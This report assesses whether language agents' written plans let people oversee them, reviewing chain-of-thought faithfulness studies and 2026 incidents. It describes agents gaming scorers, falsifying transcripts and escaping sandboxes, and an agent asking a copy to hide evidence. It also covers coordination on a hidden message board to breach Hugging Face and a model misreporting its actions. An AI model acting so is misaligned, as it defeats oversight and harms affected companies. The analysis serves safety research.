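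Monitorability is a weaker property. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes it as whether a monitor (a person or program that reads the reasoning) can detect a particular behaviour from it. Suppose the travel program also writes, "The corporate rate needs an employee number, so I'll use the one on the sample form." Its reasoning still gives the wrong explanation for the choice of hotel, but a monitor can detect the fraud.

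*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures this by adding something to a task that helps the model succeed, then checking whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition was responsible:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of successful runs that the monitor puts down to the addition}}{\text{smallest share of successful runs that must be due to it}},\ 1\right)$$

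Suppose a coding agent solves 20 of 100 problems by itself, and 80 of 100 when the answers are in its folder. At least 60 of those 80 successes (0.75) are due to the answers. If the monitor attributes 30 of the 80 (0.375) to the answers, its score is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. A monitor that attributed every success to the answers would score 1, so testers also have to count false alarms.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need both properties for different parts of their argument. People need monitorable text to catch a dangerous plan before the agent acts, and faithful text to predict from the agent's stated reasons what it will do in a new situation.

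### An experiment from 2023 and two replies

The dispute over faithfulness goes back largely to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue in the prompt that favoured one answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example before the question was (A). In another, the user wrote that he thought the answer was (B) but was curious what the model thought. The models sometimes switched to the favoured answer and wrote an argument for it that never mentioned the cue.

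Chua, Rees and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the design from three such cues to nine. They measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The increase was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the answer and 67 points when the prompt contained a bad argument for it. The researchers then read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5, or a version of it that they had trained further, gave the answer the cue pointed to. For most cues, the reasoning never mentioned the cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion 4% of the time.

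On one set of exam questions, 27% of all GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was internally consistent and supported its wrong answer. For example, when asked what would produce stronger economic growth, the model chose a falling stock of capital goods, arguing that this could mean businesses were investing in newer technology. A grader who checked only for internal consistency would have accepted this argument.

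Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the 2023 experiment at the end of their paper. They see that a model inside an agent might write plans that do not reliably promote the agent's goal, because of a bias that the plans never mention. They give two reasons for not being much moved by this:

- Turpin and colleagues produced the errors by biasing the prompts, and the models inside language agents "would not be given biased prompts".
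- When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similarly biased prompts on GPT-4, it did not give incorrect answers or reasoning, so they doubt that the result holds for newer models.

Their trial with GPT-4 was informal, and they do not report how many prompts they used. It also tested whether cues changed the model's answers, which is slightly different from testing faithfulness. If a cue does not change the answer, there is no influence to report, so the trial cannot show whether the written reasoning would report one. A proper test has to find cues that do change the newer models' answers and then examine the reasoning in those cases.

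### What newer models leave out

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran that test. They compared three reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to reason at length before answering, with seven ordinary models. Cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" switched the reasoning models' answers about 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% from chance variation. They counted how often the written reasoning for a switched answer described the cue's influence, rather than merely repeating the cue.

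DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its ordinary counterpart. No ordinary model described the influence more than 13% of the time. GPT-4o, an ordinary model that succeeded the one in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's trial, described the influence of a long argument for a particular answer only 2% of the time. Models newer than GPT-3.5 therefore still often leave out what influenced their answers, though reasoning models do so less often.

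Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers typically train ordinary models with rewards for the whole response, including the reasoning. A grader who doesn't know that the professor changed the answer will probably prefer a confident argument to one that ends "I should respect the professor's choice". When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o play the grader, it did prefer the unfaithful responses. This evidence is indirect, because they did not have the graders that the companies used. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards for correct final answers, which put no such pressure on the reasoning.

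Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

Young (2026), who cites these figures in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 questions each, with and without the same six types of hint. Excluding one type of hint that only reordered the answers, hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the hinted runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So in about one hinted run in ten, the hint changed the answer without being acknowledged. A model's parameter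 count hardly predicted how faithful its reasoning was.

Models in these studies often left out what influenced their answers, but the studies do not establish how often this happens. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a more lenient judge. He also classified the same 10,276 cases in two ways, which gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. For the hint about an expert's opinion, the rates were 54% and 97%, depending on whether mentioning the expert was enough to count as acknowledging the hint.

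Training can reduce the problem. Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to respond to prompts that suggested an answer the same way it had responded without the suggestion. This cut the effect of a user's suggestion from 23 points to 3, and the average effect of eight other cues from 43 points to 27. But the training taught the model to ignore cues and did not teach it to report them. The method also needs a version of each prompt without the cue, and developers can supply one only for influences they have thought of.

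### Memory as a biased prompt

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also replied that agents would not receive biased prompts. This is reasonable for the scaffold's template, which the developers write, but much of the prompt comes from elsewhere. Isabella's memory stream filled up with other agents' ideas for her party. A coding agent reads error logs, web pages and messages from strangers, and may take notes on them. Any of this text can act as a bias, even if nobody intended it to, when it changes the model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

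Several cues in the studies resemble what an agent would find in its memory. The table gives the share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The examples in the second column are this report's own.

| Cue in the prompt | Where an agent might meet it | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question", with an answer | A note of its own earlier decision | 36% (Young) |
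| A wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | The record of an earlier step | 0–10% (Chua and Evans, reasoning models) |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | A user's reply | Near 0% (Chua and Evans) |
| A long argument for one answer | A message from another agent | 16–47% (Chua and Evans, reasoning models) |
| An expert's opinion | A web page or email | 54% (Young) |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | A leaked document | 79% (Young) |

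The models mostly failed to acknowledge that their own supposed past answers had influenced them. This matters for agents because an agent's memory consists largely of records of what it has done. Suppose a company's purchasing agent chose a courier in January because it was the cheapest, and noted the choice. Each month the note comes back into the prompt, and the model chooses the same courier and writes a new justification, such as reliable tracking. By December the file may contain one judgement and eleven repetitions, though it looks like twelve separate judgements. The courier's prices may also have doubled since January.

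An agent that sticks with its earlier choices isn't necessarily behaving badly, and people often do the same. But someone who reads its reasons would wrongly expect it to switch when the tracking fails, when only deleting the note from January would make it switch.

The comparison with memory is an inference, since both studies used multiple-choice questions and neither gave a model files to maintain. Chua and Evans warn that their tasks are artificial. Planted cues may be unlike what an agent usually encounters, but Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings.

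### Reasons before and reasons after

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply. In a cruder measure than his main one, Young searched both for words connected with the hints, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Such words appeared in the reasoning about 88% of the time and in the reply about 29% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

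This matters for language agents because a scaffold may store only the model's reply. If the model works out a plan in its chain of thought and then writes a tidy version to the file, the file will lack the reasoning where the real influences were most likely to appear. An inspector would also need the chain of thought, which companies often keep from outsiders. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested only open models because the reasoning of closed models is not public.

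Hao and colleagues asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 questions for which one item appeared in over 99% of answers. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought as if the model had written it. One version said to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another said to avoid him out of hatred for humans. With the sentence inserted, the expected item appeared in 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the version.

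This result favours Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on the main question. If the model had made its decision first and added the reasoning afterwards, changing the reasoning would not have changed the decision. But Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted the reasoning of earlier Claude models, found that the effect on the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

But Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. The models admitted to the milder reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time, and to the hateful one 1%, 5% and 18% of the time. They usually gave a harmless explanation instead, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini liken reading an agent's plans to asking people for their reasons. On this evidence, what an agent wrote before it acted is a much better guide to its reasons than its explanation afterwards, so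 an investigator should start with the logs.

### When a task is too hard to do silently

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning need not be completely faithful to be useful for safety. They suggest that a model's misconduct might show up in its chain of thought either because the model tends to think out loud even when it doesn't need to, or because it can't do the task otherwise.

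The argument from necessity rests on the structure of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information passes through a Transformer's stack of layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it out as text, which the network then reads from the first layer. Suppose each layer can carry out at most one step of an argument and a network has 60 layers. A problem with 200 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least four passes through the stack, so the model must write something down at least three times. People can normally understand what it writes, because the model learned to write from human language.

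The cue experiments are weak evidence about such tasks. A model can pick the answer that a professor prefers without long reasoning, so it can leave the professor out of its written reasoning and still pick that answer. Low rates of acknowledgement on these questions do not show that a model could plan a complicated fraud over several weeks without writing down the important parts. In support of this, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which hard tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

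Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploited flaws in their tasks often wrote things like "Let's hack", and that monitors could catch more misconduct by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. That is encouraging for monitors, who care more about models breaking rules than about models giving in to social pressure.

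As Young recounts, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. The hints made the tasks easy, so the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. If so, only their tendency to think out loud could have revealed that they used the hints, and it rarely did.

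Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a model has to write out reasoning to complete a task, it might write down only the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. An agent that wants to move money out of an account, for example, may have to write out the calculations but not its reason for moving the money. Some dangerous actions also need hardly any reasoning, such as deleting a company's database, which may take one command. As models become able to do more reasoning in a single forward pass, fewer tasks will require them to write it out.

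A language agent's files have a similar strength and the same limit. The agent has to use them to carry out a plan that lasts for weeks, but a harmless-looking note can serve a hidden purpose.

Korbak and colleagues also call monitorability fragile. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, models might learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of their real reasons. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training could gradually favour models whose misconduct the monitor misses. *Learning to Be Monitored* proposes training methods meant to improve monitorability. Anyone using them will have to check that the model has learned to reveal what influences it, not just to write what monitors look for.

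### A decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output.

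OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide things, and don't show that it hides things without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from necessity. OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

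Better behaviour can make up for worse monitoring if the improvement is large enough. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of the cases, so they miss two. If its successor misbehaves in only 10 tasks but monitors catch 60%, they miss four. A count of flags is also hard to interpret by itself, since it falls both when a model behaves better and when a monitor detects less. If the monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of the apparent improvement could come from the decline in monitorability.

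OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning is still a core goal of its research, but that the results show a need to check alignment in ways that do not depend on the chain of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped that readable plans would let people avoid much of the work of understanding the network itself, but the need for these other checks means that work is necessary after all.

### Reasoning without words

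Changes in network design are another threat to written reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, in part of Astra. In a looped Transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. The intermediate results are lists of numbers rather than text, and researchers sometimes call them neuralese. Studies have found that such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use them.

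Loops weaken the argument from necessity by making the network deeper without adding any text. If one block of 10 layers in the 60-layer network runs 12 times, a single pass can carry out up to 170 steps instead of 60. The problem with 200 steps then takes two passes instead of four, and the model has to write something down only once. With more loops, it could solve the problem without writing anything before the answer.

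After the first press report about Astra's design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects that monitoring may become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline in Astra's monitorability to the loops, and if Pachocki is right, they may not be the cause.

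Several experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, fearing that other companies might take the technique further until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

A looped model inside a language agent would still have to write its plans into the files, since looping doesn't carry anything from one call to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that their argument still holds, because it concerns what an agent stores. But the stored plan would come from reasoning that nobody, including the developer, could read. It would be more like the replies in Young's study, which mostly left out the hints, than like the chains of thought that mentioned them.

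Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He said this would take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. One such specification might limit how many steps a network may carry out between one written word and the next. Developers could calculate the number of steps from a model's design before training it.

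## Whether the agents of 2026 fit the argument's assumptions

In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drew their examples from agents in a simulated town and in Minecraft. Coding agents now work on real computers for hours, and developers train the models inside them for that job. The 2023 safety argument relies on five conditions:

1. The agent's goal comes from a written sentence, not from a reward.
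2. The underlying model has no information that its replies drive an agent.
3. The underlying model is no more capable than the job requires.
4. The model can pursue a long-term plan only by writing it into a memory that people can read.
5. A person or a less capable AI system reads that memory in time to stop the agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call limiting the model's capability the safest path but do not treat it as strictly necessary. The stronger the model, the more their argument depends on the other four conditions.

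### Rewards for finishing the task

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on agent tasks. The model gets a written task and a computer, takes many steps, and submits a result. A program or another model scores the result, and the score is the reward.

OpenAI describes two such tasks in its technical report on the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it into its submission. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward.

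Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast agents that learn from rewards with agents that receive their task as a sentence, but both agents here had a reward as well as a task in plain English. The task was to rebuild a library, but any submission that matched the original earned the reward. This is the same kind of mistake that sent the racing boat round the lagoon, except that here the mistake is in how the result was checked.

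OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs. It found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the attack, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased in one of them. It says it has patched the vast majority of the loopholes it has seen. It also says the line between cheating and useful shortcuts is hard to draw, because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

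### Three answers for one model

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into similar behaviour in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

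In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task disallowed. METR counts this as cheating and detected more of it in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
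| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

For example, suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 57% if METR discards the three attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if METR counts cheating as success. Only the first figure is below half, so the time horizon would be shorter than these tasks under METR's usual method and longer under the other two.

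METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. They are better evidence of whether it followed its instructions. If stating a goal in plain English removed reward misspecification, the model would seldom cheat and the three estimates would be close together, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The model is unlikely to have misunderstood so many tasks, so training had probably made it pursue a passing score by any means that worked.

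METR did not test that explanation, but it believes the wording of the tasks and of the scaffold's prompts can also change how often a model cheats. Better wording might therefore have reduced the cheating, though it would not undo what the model had learned from earlier rewards.

### What the model knows about its situation

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model would not know it was part of an agent, but current designs give it that information. Claude Code's model decides when to open its topic files, so it must have some description of them. OpenAI trains its frontier models to start helper agents, divide work among them and exchange information through a collaboration tool, which requires information about how the system around the model works.

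METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. This would affect the edit test, since an experimenter who negates "Do not harm humans" has to do it in a simulation. METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, because OpenAI had been able to catch it. METR says it might worry more if later models behaved much better, since they could have learned to evade the monitors. It adds that the usual tests before release can't settle whether this has happened, because finding out takes deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though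 METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make an agent behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked.

### Stronger models and longer runs

Developers kept improving the models themselves, rather than stopping at models like GPT-4 and improving only the rest of the agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means the model could, with the right tools and access, find new security flaws and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help.

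Improving only the rest of the agent may also be less safe than hoped. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the systems around it and join the other agents in cheating. A GPT-4 agent with a very long memory would be less able to do damage, but it too would have more time to run out of permitted options.

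GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the same tension. OpenAI shelved the model in late September 2026, before its planned October release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

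*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. This matters for stored text because the model writes much of it. If an agent changes a customer's contract but notes "Drafted a change for approval", both its next call and anyone who inspects the file will start from a false record.

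OpenAI found these faults before release by testing the model's behaviour. To correct them, it will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The 2023 argument implies that a developer whose agent exceeds its authority should be able to correct it by writing "Ask before you go beyond the task", but OpenAI evidently does not think such an instruction would be enough.

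It is unclear whether newer models keep to their limits better or worse than older ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, though harder to monitor, violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. The two organisations used different tests, so both findings could be right.

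### A shared memory that nobody had planned

The Hugging Face attack arose from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the agents on computers that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. It switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

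Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. They talked on a message board that they had improvised on a server meant only for supplying software. Agents in training had already learned to leave notes on shared systems, often as external memory, and others that found the notes had inferred that they could collaborate.

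METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which gave them control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copies of four private code repositories.

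Investigators could tell from the text which agents coordinated the work and why the others followed. In this respect the text was as informative as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could have hoped. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined because it might help the group cheat. They wanted to understand the scoring more than they wanted to steal answers.

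A false belief explains much of this. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer. But they believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code in a forbidden way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the code alone would probably have passed. The agents' days of effort make sense if they wanted to pass and believed that the grader existed, just as Maya's walk to the shop makes sense if she believes it is open.

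A reader of the agents' written goals, though, would not have predicted some of their behavior. Each agent's instructions told it to solve its own task in the permitted way, but some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents had little budget left or thought they would fail anyway, which makes their choice less surprising.

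The incident also shows that a plan can be in readable text outside the memory that people expect to read. Someone who inspected only the files that OpenAI had given each agent would have missed the board. The plan also didn't belong to any single agent. The agent that started the main board passed its research to a new agent with the same task, which then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

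Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a model is safer inside a language agent because it has to specify each action in natural language. But METR found that some of the record was also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different action or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it cannot rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers, and they showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning.

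OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding in transcripts from OpenAI, but the two accounts may describe different logs or different attempts.

### Two months of warnings

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini greatly lower the estimated probability that power-seeking grows into a catastrophe, but this reduction depends on someone reading the text soon enough. OpenAI's account describes several occasions when its staff had evidence of the problem.

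| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started leaving one another notes during training | No response at the time |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the message board |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during ExploitGym | Responders traced the activity to the test and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
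| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, on which they had gained administrator control | Took the server offline, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new board and reached the internet again | No response at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response at the time |
| 19–20 July | | Detected suspicious activity, linked it to the attack and began containment |

People at OpenAI had found the first board weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that it existed or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. The staff who saw the board could read its text, but they treated it as a technical problem with a test. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI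 accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

OpenAI had a program for monitoring written reasoning, but it focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs like this one.

The agents produced too much text for people to read unaided. They posted more than nine messages or files a minute for five days. Reading these at five seconds each would have taken one person 97 hours without a break, and the transcripts were far longer, often millions of tokens each. METR sent three investigators for six days, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading.

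This is close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal that a less capable AI system should check the plans, and it worked only partly. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol lied but could not rule it out, and Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

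OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI built the system after studying this attack.

A later incident is a better test. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, when the new message board went undetected for 11 days. But OpenAI had said in August that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the slow part of the process was the staff response.

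Other developers have similar problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases of agents going against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

### Instructions that agents followed

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and scaffold from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could be less than 1% of the rate with the plainer prompts OpenAI uses for research. The Codex prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. This is the strongest recent evidence for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that developers can constrain an agent with sentences, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and changed the scaffold along with the text.

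It is puzzling that the Codex prompt works when the agents ignored ExploitGym's own rule about which flaw to use. One possible reason is that ExploitGym's instructions included a warning that an agent would fail if it used any other route, which makes the rule sound like a condition for passing. An agent that cares about its score then has a reason to hide a breach as well as to avoid one. The Codex prompt is about how the agent should behave, whether or not anyone is scoring it.

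Readable text also exposed some problems early. OpenAI found the incidents it shared with METR by monitoring its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR credits this partly to OpenAI's policy of not penalising what models write in their chain of thought. When OpenAI had a second model review actions that needed special permission in some of the July transcripts, it flagged most of the dangerous ones.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs very many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the July tests. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would break out of their task with a plain prompt, about ten still would with the better prompt. In July, one agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.
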